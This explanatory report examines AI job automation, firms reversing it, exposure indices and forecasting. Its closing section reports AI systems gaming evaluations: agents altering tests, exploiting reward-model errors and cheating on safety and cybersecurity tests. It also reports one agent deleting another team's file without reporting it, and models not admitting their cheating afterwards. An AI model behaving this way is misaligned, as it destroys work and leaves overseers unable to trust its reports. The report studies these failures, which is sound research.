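Among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to still be employed after a month. In a later version of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also found no fall in the productivity of the people hired. These findings are evidence against the possibility that recruiters were simply more lenient with people the AI had interviewed, because the extra hires should then have been worse.

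The researchers attribute the gain largely to consistency. Human interviewers and the AI had the same guide to the questions, but the AI followed it more evenly while still responding to each applicant. Consistency is different from a recruiter's intuition, so the result suggests that these interviews needed less intuition than the recruiters believed. Workers' confidence that their job needs human judgement is therefore weak evidence that it does.

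Interviews for senior jobs may be another matter, because they follow a script less closely. The AI also left the hiring decision to people, and they needed about twice as long to review its interviews as human ones, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Technical faults affected 7% of the AI's interviews, and 5% of applicants ended theirs because they didn't want to talk to an AI. (After the study, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the firm.)

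### Whole freelance projects

In both studies, people remained responsible for the result. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do entire jobs alone. Its 240 projects included animating a product, drawing up a floor plan and building a web game. Freelancers had done most of the projects for paying clients, and the median project had taken a person 11.5 hours. The AI received the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

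The evaluators judge each project as a whole because checklists didn't work well. An AI could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. To this extent, the index tests judgement like the baker's, which nobody has managed to write down.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of the next best model in its comparison.

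Not all of this rise came from learning unwritten standards. Many of the failures in 2025 were crude. About 18% of the AI's submissions had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, including videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. For the mid-2026 results, the testers also gave the models up to 24 hours per project and had a second AI criticise each draft. But a complete file isn't enough to pass, so Fable 5.2 must now be meeting professional standards on about two projects in five, which shows that such standards are within AI's reach.

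A success rate of 41.3% may already be high enough to make trying AI first worthwhile. In 2025 the evaluators needed about 11 minutes to judge a project. If a firm spends 11 minutes checking the AI's attempt, and a person does the work by hand if the attempt fails, an 11.5-hour project takes about 6.9 hours of human time on average.

That is probably too optimistic, because the evaluators had the professional's version to compare with, and bad work is quick to reject, while better work can take longer to check. GPT-5.5, for example, submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude. The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%.

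### What the index leaves out

Mazeika and colleagues needed projects that they could give to any AI and judge on the spot. They therefore excluded:

- physical work
- work that requires a team or contact with the client
- open-ended jobs, such as long-term contracts
- work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking
- most kinds of writing, partly because AI could already do many of those projects.

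They also made sure that each brief and its files contained everything needed to finish the project.

Leaving out writing probably makes the index's score too low as a measure of freelance work in general. The other exclusions matter more here because they remove many of the kinds of work where unwritten work occurs. A designer who has worked with a client for years knows that "modern" means no curves and that the client's partner has to approve the colours. In the index, either the brief includes these details or the project doesn't depend on them. The index also excludes customer service, recruiting and project management, so it provides little evidence about jobs like those at Klarna or Commonwealth Bank.

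A test on one employer's own work had a less impressive result. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. This may be because an employer's own tasks depend more on what colleagues already know, or because Epoch has high standards, which a better model might meet next year.

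### Work that nobody recorded

Customer support is close to ideal for AI that learns from examples, because the whole job takes place in a chat window and the software saves it. Most work isn't recorded so completely. An engineer who is worried about rust may reject a drawing and explain why only in a corridor conversation. The only record is then a revised drawing with a thicker bracket, which doesn't include the reason for the change.

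Firms can record more of the work, and meeting transcripts and factory cameras already capture things no manual contains. But workers who expect firms to use the recordings to replace them have a reason to withhold what they know, just as GM's workers had a reason to withhold their suggestions. Outcomes can also be slow to appear. For example, nobody can yet label this year's engine designs as good or bad.

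The experts may also leave before the system has learned from them, as Ford says many of its veterans did. Old records help only with problems the experts had already met. When a new material or kind of fault appears, someone has to work out the first good answers.

A subtler version of this problem can arise even if the experts stay. The top agents in the support study came to follow the tool's suggestions as readily as everyone else, although this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that if the best agents contribute fewer ideas of their own, later versions of the tool may be worse at solving new problems. They found no sign of this, but the study was too short to rule it out.

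### Fewer junior posts

People usually become experts by first doing easier work, which AI often takes over. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) cites two studies of junior jobs. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found a 13% relative fall in employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and by August 2026 they put the gap at 19%. The other study found that firms adopting AI reduced junior hiring by 22%, starting in 2023. Firms that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring, so AI may not have caused the whole drop.

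A firm that hires fewer juniors could take years to notice that it is running short of experts. Suppose a firm has the 20 experts it needs, and one retires each year. It hires two juniors a year, and half of them become experts after eight years. If it hires 22% fewer juniors, it will still have 20 experts eight years later. After that it gains an average of 0.78 experts a year and loses one, so after another 20 years it has about 16.

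AI might also make training more effective. The firm in this example would maintain its 20 experts if AI raised the share of juniors who become experts from half to 64%. There is some reason for hope, since the support agents progressed faster with AI and worked quickly even when the tool was down. But *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of how people acquire elite skills, treats the outage result as an exception in a literature that mostly measures people while they are using AI. Finishing a support chat quickly is also a very different skill from knowing why an engine will fail.

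The loss of junior posts would matter most if AI improved enough to replace beginners and then stalled. If it went on to learn the experts' work too, the firm would need fewer experts. Managers who cut junior posts now are betting, knowingly or not, that AI will learn that work, and if they are wrong, they may not find out for a decade.

### What should change each side's mind?

A harder version of the Remote Labor Index would be a good test. Researchers could remove from each brief whatever the client took for granted, let the AI question the client, and ask the client a year later whether the work had held up. Experienced freelancers who had never met the client would do the same projects. If the AI did as well as the freelancers, supporters of the first explanation should accept that it can find out unwritten requirements about as well as a capable newcomer. If new models kept improving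 on complete briefs but not on the incomplete ones, supporters of the fourth explanation should stop assuming that the next version will solve the problem.

Another experiment could test whether AI learns from experts in particular. A company would train one support tool on its best agents' chats and another on average agents' chats, then assign new agents to one tool or the other at random. If both tools helped equally, the gain would come from something more ordinary, such as fluent English or ready-made sentences. If the first tool helped much more, especially with difficult problems, the experts' chats must have contained skill that the other chats lacked.

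Neither experiment would show whether AI can manage after the experts have gone. Testing that would mean following firms for several years after their veterans left to see how they handled faults that had never occurred before. The fourth explanation would be much more plausible if firms with good AI coped as well as firms that had kept their veterans. If the firms with AI had to hire veterans again despite complete records and current models, that would be strong evidence for the first explanation.

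## What reversals mean for forecasts of AI replacing workers

Forecasts of how many jobs AI will replace often start from an exposure index, a score for how many of an occupation's tasks a technology could perform or speed up. Even an index that is accurate for every task can lead to a bad forecast, because a firm may automate nine tenths of a job and then find that it still needs a person for the rest.

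### How an exposure index is built

Most indices start from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Experts, crowd workers or language models then rate each task. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) scores a task 0 if there is no credible and economic way to automate it, 1 if technology only assists the person doing it, 2 if a machine could take over a meaningful part while people remain central, and 3 if a machine could take over a large share.

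The score for the whole occupation is usually a weighted average:

$E = \sum_t w_t e_t$

Here $e_t$ is the rating of task $t$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and $w_t$ is the task's importance weight. The weights add up to 1. If a job has ten equally important tasks and a machine could do nine of them, the job's exposure is 0.9.

The ratings can be crude. Gupta and Kumar, whose index covers AI agents, mark a task down by 25% if its description contains a word like "negotiate" or "counsel", which suggests that the task depends on dealing with people. Negotiating prices is therefore marked down, but consulting with clients after a sale to resolve problems isn't, because "consult" isn't on the list. They acknowledge that this tends to make their scores too high.

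"Exposed" also means less than many readers assume. *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues, counts a task as exposed if a language model would at least halve the time it takes, so a job in which every task is exposed might still take half as many hours as before. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* reports the paper's estimate that about 80% of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and 19% could have half or more.

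*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* treats exposure, adoption, task reassignment and employment change as separate stages. An exposure index measures only the first. Most firms that reverse automation have gone through the first three, so their experience provides evidence about what the index leaves out.

### Frey and Osborne's 47%

*The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, contains the most famous estimate in this field, that 47% of US employment is at high risk of computerisation. Frey and Osborne worked with machine-learning researchers to judge whether computers could do each of 70 occupations. They then trained an algorithm on those judgements and used it to score all 702 occupations in their data.

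Frey and Osborne estimated what computers might be able to do within perhaps a decade or two. They said they were not predicting how many jobs would disappear, but people often cite their 47% figure as a failed forecast because more Americans have jobs now than in 2013.

A better objection is that people with the same job title do different things. Gupta and Kumar report that when Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn accounted for these differences, the share of jobs at high risk fell to between 9% and 14% across the OECD countries.

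Later indices measure different things. Michael Webb compared the texts of patents with descriptions of tasks. Edward Felten and colleagues linked progress in AI to the human abilities that each occupation requires. Scores on the two indices have a correlation of only 0.31, so an occupation can score high on one and not on the other. Frey and Osborne found the most risk in low-paid work, but Eloundou and colleagues later found the most exposure in well-paid jobs that require a degree.

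Gupta and Kumar think these indices are too low for AI agents, which can handle the hand-offs between tasks. They project that by 2030, 93.2% of the 236 occupations they studied will be at moderate risk or higher in the San Francisco Bay Area. But even credit analysts and judges, who are among the most exposed, score no more than 0.47, below the high-risk threshold of 0.65. Exposure also doesn't predict replacement, since a court can't replace its judges just because software writes good rulings.

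### When tasks multiply

In many jobs, doing one task badly lowers the value of the others. If a lawyer drafts a contract perfectly but names the wrong buyer, the good drafting is worth very little. An average doesn't capture this, because it treats each task's value as independent of the others.

The economist Michael Kremer built a model of such work in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together. In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Gans and Goldfarb apply this idea to a worker with a fixed amount of time and several tasks, some of which a machine can take over.

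Here is an example with invented numbers, for a job with ten tasks. Each quality is the chance of doing the task correctly.

| Who does the work | Average quality | Chance that everything is right |
|---|---|---|
| A person does all ten tasks, at 0.95 each | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| A machine does nine at 0.99, and a person does one at 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| A machine does nine at 0.99 and the tenth at 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

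The person does the one remaining task slightly better than before because they have more time for it, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism. Full automation lowers average quality by only 5%, but it roughly halves the chance that the work is right and makes the result worse than before the firm had any machines. This firm would probably bring a person back, but only for the tenth task.

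In the full model, the quality of a task is proportional to the time the worker spends on it. A worker with $n$ tasks starts by doing each at quality $q$. If the firm automates $k$ of them, output rises as long as the quality of the machine's work, $\theta$, satisfies

$\theta > q\left(\frac{n-k}{n}\right)^{(n-k)/k}$

If a job has ten tasks, automating one raises output even if the machine does it only 39% as well as the person did. The person has 11% more time for each of the other nine, and nine improvements of 11% together multiply output by 2.58, which is enough to offset the machine's worse work. The formula exaggerates the benefit for careful workers, since someone who already gets a task right 95% of the time can't become 11% better at it. But it explains why a firm may reasonably tolerate a mediocre machine for a minor task.

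Gans and Goldfarb state three results:

1. Looking at each task separately is not enough, because automating one task changes how much the firm gains from automating another.
2. Firms automate in jumps. They may need to automate several tasks together, even if the machines improve smoothly. (The chaining model predicts jumps too, but because a person can check several steps at once.)
3. Workers' pay can rise under partial automation, because the tasks they still do affect the value of everything else.

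They conclude that indices which add up tasks will overstate displacement when the tasks depend on each other in this way.

### Pay, demand and the last task

Suppose perfect work in the ten-task example is worth $100,000 a year. The firm gets about $88,600 with a person on the tenth task and $45,700 with a machine. The person is therefore worth up to $42,900 to the firm for doing a single task, which leaves room for a raise.

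The raise may not last. If the machine's quality at the tenth task rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the person is worth only $15,500 to the firm. If the machine costs nothing to run, a firm that pays the person $30,000 should switch to the machine once its quality passes about 0.64, well below the person's 0.97. Employment at the firm doesn't change until the machine reaches that point, and then the firm cuts the job.

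A reader of Imas's essay drew the same conclusion about white-collar jobs: workers would become more and more valuable until their value suddenly dropped. Imas explains part of the reason. A firm that spends $10 million to automate one task must keep most of its staff if the job includes 19 other tasks that still need people, but it can save all their wages if that task is the last one. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers than about management consultants, although consultants score higher on the usual indices. Most of a long-haul driver's job is driving, which one good system could take over.

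How many workers lose their jobs also depends on demand. In Imas's example, ten workers who each made one calculator a day learn to make ten, and nine of them lose their jobs unless lower prices lead customers to buy more.

The effect on workers also depends on which tasks the machine takes. Gans makes this point in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, using work by Autor and Neil Thompson. Software that takes over an accounting clerk's routine entries leaves the clerk with the exceptions and the clients, so fewer people can do the job and those who can may earn more. Software that takes over the hardest part of a job lets more people do what is left, and pay may fall while employment rises. An exposure index gives equally exposed occupations the same score, but Autor told Stanford HAI, a research institute, that such occupations can have opposite outcomes.

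The O-ring model is also imperfect, because it multiplies the quality of all the tasks in a job, so that one bad task ruins the result. A barista who miscounts the oat milk can still make good coffee, so a simple sum fits stock counting at Starbucks better. When people catch and repair each other's mistakes, one bad task doesn't ruin the result either. Most jobs probably fall somewhere between the two models.

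If a company automates a job and then brings people back only for billing disputes, forecasters can see which task kept the whole job from being automated. An exposure score doesn't give them that information.

### IBM's 94%

People often make a similar mistake with the share of cases that a machine handles. IBM's AskHR assistant answers employees' questions about human resources. It had more than 11.5 million interactions in 2024, and only 6% had to go to a human specialist, according to IBM's *Embracing the future of HR by becoming an AI-first enterprise*.

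It doesn't follow that AskHR does 94% of the work. Assume that each request it passes on takes a person ten times as long as one of the others would have. Out of 100 requests, the 94 easy ones would take 94 units of time and the six hard ones take 60. The share of the work left to people is

$\frac{6 \times 10}{94 + 6 \times 10} \approx 39\%$

The factor of ten is an assumption. The share would be 24% if hard requests took five times as long as easy ones, and 56% if they took 20 times as long. Hard requests almost certainly take longer. AskHR answers many questions like "Where can I see my payslip?", while Fortune (2024) reported that people still dealt with poor performance and misconduct. One misconduct case could easily take several days.

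IBM uses the 94% figure inconsistently. IBM's *Transforming HR support with agentic AI* gives it as the containment rate for "common questions", so it may not cover uncommon ones. The product page *watsonx Orchestrate handles 94% of our common HR tasks* claims that IBM cut HR "workloads by 94%", which treats a share of requests as a share of work.

IBM's HR operating budget suggests a smaller effect. It fell by 40% in four years, which is a big saving, but the department evidently still had plenty to do. The 40% doesn't measure how much work was automated, because the budget also covers things employees never ask about, and IBM credits AskHR with only part of the fall.

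AskHR may do some work that nobody did before. In 2025 it received about 51 messages per employee, according to IBM's *AskHR*, a history of the project. A single conversation can include several messages, but people probably also ask a chatbot things they wouldn't have phoned anyone about. Those extra questions raise the share of requests that the chatbot handles without saving anyone any time.

The people who handled the remaining 6% also helped make the automation a success. Soon after launching AskHR, IBM closed its HR phone line and email address and withdrew dedicated support from 21,000 managers. Satisfaction fell to −35 on a scale from −100 to +100. It later rose to +74, which IBM partly credits to changes that let managers reach a live expert faster.

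### Why IBM is hiring

In February 2026, IBM said it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year. In *The Work AI Handed Back*, Illingworth (2026) groups IBM with Ford and Commonwealth Bank as companies that had overlooked what their employees were doing.

IBM itself gives a different explanation for its plan to triple entry-level hiring. Its head of HR, Nickle LaMoreaux, said that AI can do most of what entry-level jobs consisted of two or three years ago, and that "you have to rewrite every job" (Axios, *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI*, 2026). A junior developer who used to spend 34 hours a week coding might now work with clients or on new products. Junior HR staff will spend more time stepping in when a chatbot falls short (Fortune, 2026).

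Most of this is reinstatement, because IBM is creating new tasks for people and leaving the old ones to machines. The HR staff are a borderline case. LaMoreaux also wants to keep hiring entry-level workers so that the company doesn't run out of experienced employees later, as she explains in IBM's *The bottom rung returns as AI reshapes entry-level jobs*.

Neither IBM's article nor Axios gives the number of entry-level hires that IBM is tripling. In 2025 the company cut about 1% of its 270,000 staff, or roughly 2,700 people. If it had been hiring 500 beginners a year and now hires 1,500 (invented numbers), it would gain 1,000 junior posts, far fewer than it cut. A forecaster needs the hiring figures from before and after the increase, but the announcement gives only their ratio. IBM also sells AI, so it has a reason to present it as good for beginners.

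### What German managers say they would do

*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, November 2026) reports an experiment testing whether managers themselves distinguish between easy and hard tasks. Rost and Stephany surveyed 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy, which includes software companies, media agencies and tax consultants.

Each manager imagined that the firm had a long-term need for extra capacity in entry-level work. For a random half of the managers, the work was standardised, such as maintaining data or answering recurring questions. For the others, it required judgement and knowledge of the context, such as preparing individual recommendations. The managers then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring a beginner.

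The average was about 3.2 for the standardised work and 0.54 points lower for the complex work, after adjusting for differences between the firms. Managers also rated human review of the AI's work as more important for the complex work, but only by 0.15 points, partly because they already rated it at 4.3 out of 5 for the standardised work.

The experiment measures what managers believe about AI. It can't show whether AI is actually worse at the complex tasks. Recruiters in the Philippine interview study were wrong on this question. The managers had nothing at stake in their answers, and about 12% of the firms contacted took part. Still, managers' beliefs affect whom they hire, so the result is useful for forecasting the next year or two.

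Before the experiment, the managers had also said how they expected AI to affect their hiring over the next two years:

| Expected effect on hiring | Entry-level staff | Experienced staff |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 31.3% | 24.9% |
| No effect | 63% | 65% |
| Increase | 5.5% | 10.1% |

Rost and Stephany had predicted that AI would increase firms' demand for experienced workers to supervise it. Instead, they found an expected decline, though a smaller one than for beginners. The figures are shares of firms, not jobs, so a few firms that hire a lot could outweigh many that hire slightly less.

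Only 5.5% of the German managers expected AI to increase their entry-level hiring. In a survey that IBM cites, by the advisory firm Teneo, 67% of chief executives around the world said AI was increasing their entry-level headcount. The surveys put different questions to different companies, but a gap this wide is a good reason not to base a forecast on one survey.

Firms' expectations about AI also varied with business conditions. Among German firms whose revenue was falling and that expected it to keep falling, 41.9% thought AI would reduce their entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5% of firms with neither sustained growth nor sustained decline. This fits the earlier account of anticipatory cuts, which firms are more tempted to make when money is tight.

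### What has happened to employment

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll data on millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job displacement. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations, and the gap was still widening. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

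The 19% is a relative figure, so it would be the same whether exposed jobs for young people shrank by 19% while other jobs stayed level, or exposed jobs stayed level while the others grew by 23%. It also covers only young people, who are a small part of the workforce. If they hold a tenth of the jobs in an occupation, a 19% gap in their employment is less than 2% of all its jobs.

Customer service is the most relevant occupation here because so many of the recent reversals happened in it. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that employment of older customer service workers stayed fairly stable or kept growing while employment of younger ones fell.

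Researchers disagree about whether AI caused the gap. In an earlier version of their paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found the changes concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than helps people do it. But Rost and Stephany cite a study in which the link between AI and junior hiring weakened after controlling for remote work. Another study found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent US graduates. In Germany, the link between exposure to AI and young people's employment wasn't statistically significant after controlling for remote work and the recession.

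The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) reports that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, with no discernible fall in total headcount. According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), a Statistics Canada study found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

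Employers may still be early in adopting AI. In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026, two thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions. They expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years, Genre and Parpais report. DG Trésor, the French Treasury's economics department, says research can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, partly because adoption is still modest.

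These data matter for reversals because a firm that shrinks by not replacing people who leave has no laid-off workers to call back. If it later decides it needs beginners, it advertises more jobs, and nobody counts that as a reversal.

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting events, said 2047.

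Those dates are a poor guide to when jobs will disappear, because the question describes AI far more capable than a firm would require. A company that wants to automate its billing department doesn't need AI that also outperforms the best lawyers, and the firm in the ten-task example switched to a machine that was clearly worse than the person. The panel also answered in April and May, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index then more than doubled between mid-2026 and November.

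### Using reversals in a forecast

A forecaster who wants to take reversals into account could proceed as follows.

1. Decide what the forecast is about, for example the number of customer service jobs that will be missing in three years because of AI.
2. Separate announced cuts from gross cuts (the jobs people actually left) and net cuts (gross cuts minus the jobs that firms filled again).
3. Allow for delay, because many reversals come a year or more after the cut.
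4. Allow for better technology, because a firm may automate the same job again.
5. Add the jobs that firms never announced they were cutting.
6. Take the rate of reversals from a broad group of firms, not from a few famous cases.

Suppose firms with 100,000 customer service jobs announce 10,000 cuts in 2026 and say AI is the reason. All the numbers here are invented.

| Step | Change | Jobs missing because of AI |
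|---|---|---|
| Announced cuts | | 10,000 |
| Cancelled before anyone left | −1,000 | 9,000 |
| Would have happened without AI | −3,000 | 6,000 |
| Filled again within a year | −600 | 5,400 |
| Filled again later | −900 | 4,500 |
| Filled again, then automated successfully | +750 | 5,250 |
| Left empty when people quit, because of AI | +3,000 | 8,250 |

Gross cuts are 9,000 jobs, of which AI caused 6,000. After a year, firms have refilled 600 of those 6,000, or 10%. If only 40% of refills happen in the first year, the total will be 1,500, or 25%. The forecaster then assumes that half of those 1,500 jobs disappear again within the three years as AI improves.

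The total of 8,250 is lower than the 10,000 firms announced but much higher than the 4,500 a forecaster would get by stopping after subtracting the refilled jobs. It isn't very sensitive to reversals. If firms refilled 3,000 jobs instead of 1,500, and again automated half of them successfully, the total would fall by only 750, to 7,500. If they left 6,000 jobs empty instead of 3,000, it would rise to 11,250. In this example, a forecaster would learn more from better data on jobs left empty than from a better estimate of the rehiring rate.

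Real forecasts would need a range for each row, and the third row is the hardest to estimate. Firms know more than outsiders about why they cut jobs, but they have reasons to exaggerate AI's role.

### Famous failures are a bad base rate

The last step in the procedure is needed because news coverage is a very biased sample. Suppose 1,000 firms automate some of their customer service and 50 reverse it (these numbers are also invented). Journalists cover half of the reversals, because they make good stories, but only one in 50 of the other firms. Readers then see 25 failures and 19 successes, so most automation seems to fail, even though only 5% of the firms reversed it.

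A forecaster who relies on vendors' case studies has the opposite problem, since hardly any vendors publish their failures. The surveys of rehiring and regret don't settle the matter, because they measure different things. A sensible forecaster would start with a wide range, note which kinds of firm each survey reached, and narrow the range only when payroll records justify it.

Klarna, Ford and Starbucks are still useful examples of how automation can go wrong, and they can help identify tasks to check in another firm. They aren't a basis for estimating how many firms will have the same trouble.

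### Forecasts that are too high, and too low

Reversals most obviously suggest that forecasts are too high. A total of announced cuts includes some that firms will cancel, as well as jobs that they will refill or move abroad. Forecasters who convert an exposure score directly into job losses assume that the last tenth of a job is worth only a tenth of the whole. Both methods overstate how many people AI replaces, at least for a while.

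But a forecaster can also take reversals too seriously. A company that buys a chatbot in 2024 and gives up on it in 2026 has tested the AI of 2024. The forecaster needs to know which task the system failed at, how old it was and whether AI has since improved at that task.

Stable employment is also weak evidence that jobs are safe. In the O-ring example, the person keeps the job, and may even get a raise, until the machine becomes good enough at the last task. The payroll data on experienced workers would look much the same whether their jobs were safe for decades or only until the next AI model. This doesn't mean a collapse is coming, since some last tasks stay hard to automate for a very long time. AT&T took nearly a century to automate its telephone operators' work.

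Reversals also come only from firms that had workers to cut. A new company that uses AI for customer service from its first day has no service workers to lay off or rehire. If it takes customers from an older competitor, that competitor may cut jobs and blame weak sales. AI would have replaced those workers, but neither a count of AI layoffs nor a count of reversals would include them.

Reversals should therefore affect short-term forecasts more than long-term ones. They are a good reason to discount what firms announce for the next 12 months, because AI probably won't improve fast enough at every failed task for firms to automate it again within the year. But a reversal in 2026 should count for little in a ten-year forecast unless the firm can say what its workers do that the machine couldn't, and AI has made no progress on it since.

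## What reversals teach about overseeing a target

A firm's figures can improve while its work gets worse. In several of the earlier cases, managers chose a proxy measure such as cost per contact, worked hard to improve it, and lost something it didn't capture. They may be slow to notice, because the people who would have told them have left. At Commonwealth Bank, staff were still answering calls, so they knew that calls were increasing. If the 45 had already left, fewer people would have been there to contradict the bank's figures.

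AI developers have the same problem when they train a model to score well on a test or a rating. They have studied it more closely than most firms because they can repeat a training run under controlled conditions. Their experiments are useful to anyone who sets targets, although firms and AI models differ in important ways.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. For example, if they reward a coding agent for passing a set of tests, it may alter the tests.

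Scores can also mislead without such an obvious trick. Developers want a chatbot to give the answers people prefer, but asking people about every answer would cost too much. So they train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the chatbot to score well on it. The reward model is a proxy for people's preferences, and it makes mistakes.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much harm these mistakes do. They needed more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores, which they called gold scores, as the truth. The large model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its choices.

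In one version of the experiment, a language model wrote $n$ answers to a question and a proxy picked the one it scored highest. As $n$ grew, the proxy score of the chosen answer kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell, following the formula

$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$

Here $R$ is the gain in the gold score, and $d$ is how far the picking has moved the answers from what the model would normally write. $\alpha$ is how much the picking helps at first, and $\beta$ is how fast the proxy's mistakes use up the gain. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25 (invented values), the results are:

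| Answers to pick from | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 |

Picking from ten answers gives most of the benefit. Picking from 60,000 takes about 400 times as much work as picking from 147 and gives a result that is a third worse.

The gold score also rose and then fell when the researchers trained the language model on the proxy instead of picking among its answers. Proxies trained on more comparisons did better. A penalty for moving far from the original model had much the same effect as stopping training early.

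The gold score probably fell because the optimisation had found kinds of answers that the proxy consistently overrated. If the proxy had only ordinary random error, the gold score would still have risen, but more slowly than the proxy score.

The experiment used models from the GPT-3 family, so its exact numbers are outdated. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in training methods that have no separate reward model.

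Gao and colleagues could see the peak only because they had the gold scores. A call centre manager usually has only the proxy, which looks better every month.

### Coding tests that wear out

Tests of AI can fail in the same way. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source software projects. In each, the model changes the code to fix a reported fault, and automatic tests check the result (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). From 2024, developers used the score as a standard measure of coding ability.

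In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws. Most of these flaws were tests that rejected correct solutions. One test required a function name that was not in the problem description. The leading models OpenAI examined could also reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, so they had seen that material in training.

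There are 82 flawed problems, about 16% of the test. A model that had never seen them could hardly score above 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%. The flaws mattered less when models failed most of the problems anyway. A measure can work well over most of its range and become unreliable near the top, where people eventually push the scores.

Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, tried to build a better test. The test, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), measures whether a project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, would merge the AI's code. This is much closer to what a software company wants to know, but each task took more than 40 hours of expert work.

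Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, has stricter criteria and larger tasks than the previous version. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% to 45.5%. The score of Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, the largest drop among the six models Cognition compared.

Cognition may have tuned SWE-2 to its old test, but the new tasks may simply have exposed a weaker model. Before the new tasks, *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) had reported that SWE-2 came within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 on the old FrontierCode but scored only 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 4, where Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Cognition did at least publish SWE-2's result on the new tasks.

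FrontierCode is still a proxy for a maintainer's judgment. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, it grades code with hidden tests and a list of criteria that maintainers wrote. A maintainer doesn't read each solution, so a model could learn to satisfy the criteria with code that the maintainer would reject.

### How often AI agents cheat

The security startup Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests in December 2026. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, without reporting the deletion.

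Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and 25 such scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google's models varied widely. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released the same month as Neon, cheated in 18.6%. Faisal reports 62.8% for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash. A firm that knows only which company made its agent therefore knows little about how often the agent will cheat.

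Even at a rate of 0.8%, a company that gives its agents 10,000 tasks a day would have 80 cases of cheating a day. The real number would probably be lower, because many everyday tasks offer no tempting shortcut.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests and found that every model it checked had tried to cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives rates of 7.8% to 14.1% for five models. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, more capable models didn't clearly cheat more or less. Asking the models afterwards was no substitute for checking, because they didn't reliably admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

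### How far the comparison goes

It is hard to know when to stop, in both a firm and a training run, because the early gains are often real. Klarna's customers got faster replies, and the gold score in the reward-model experiment went up at first. A firm may then have lost the people who would have noticed a decline, whereas in training, often nobody was reading most of the answers to begin with.

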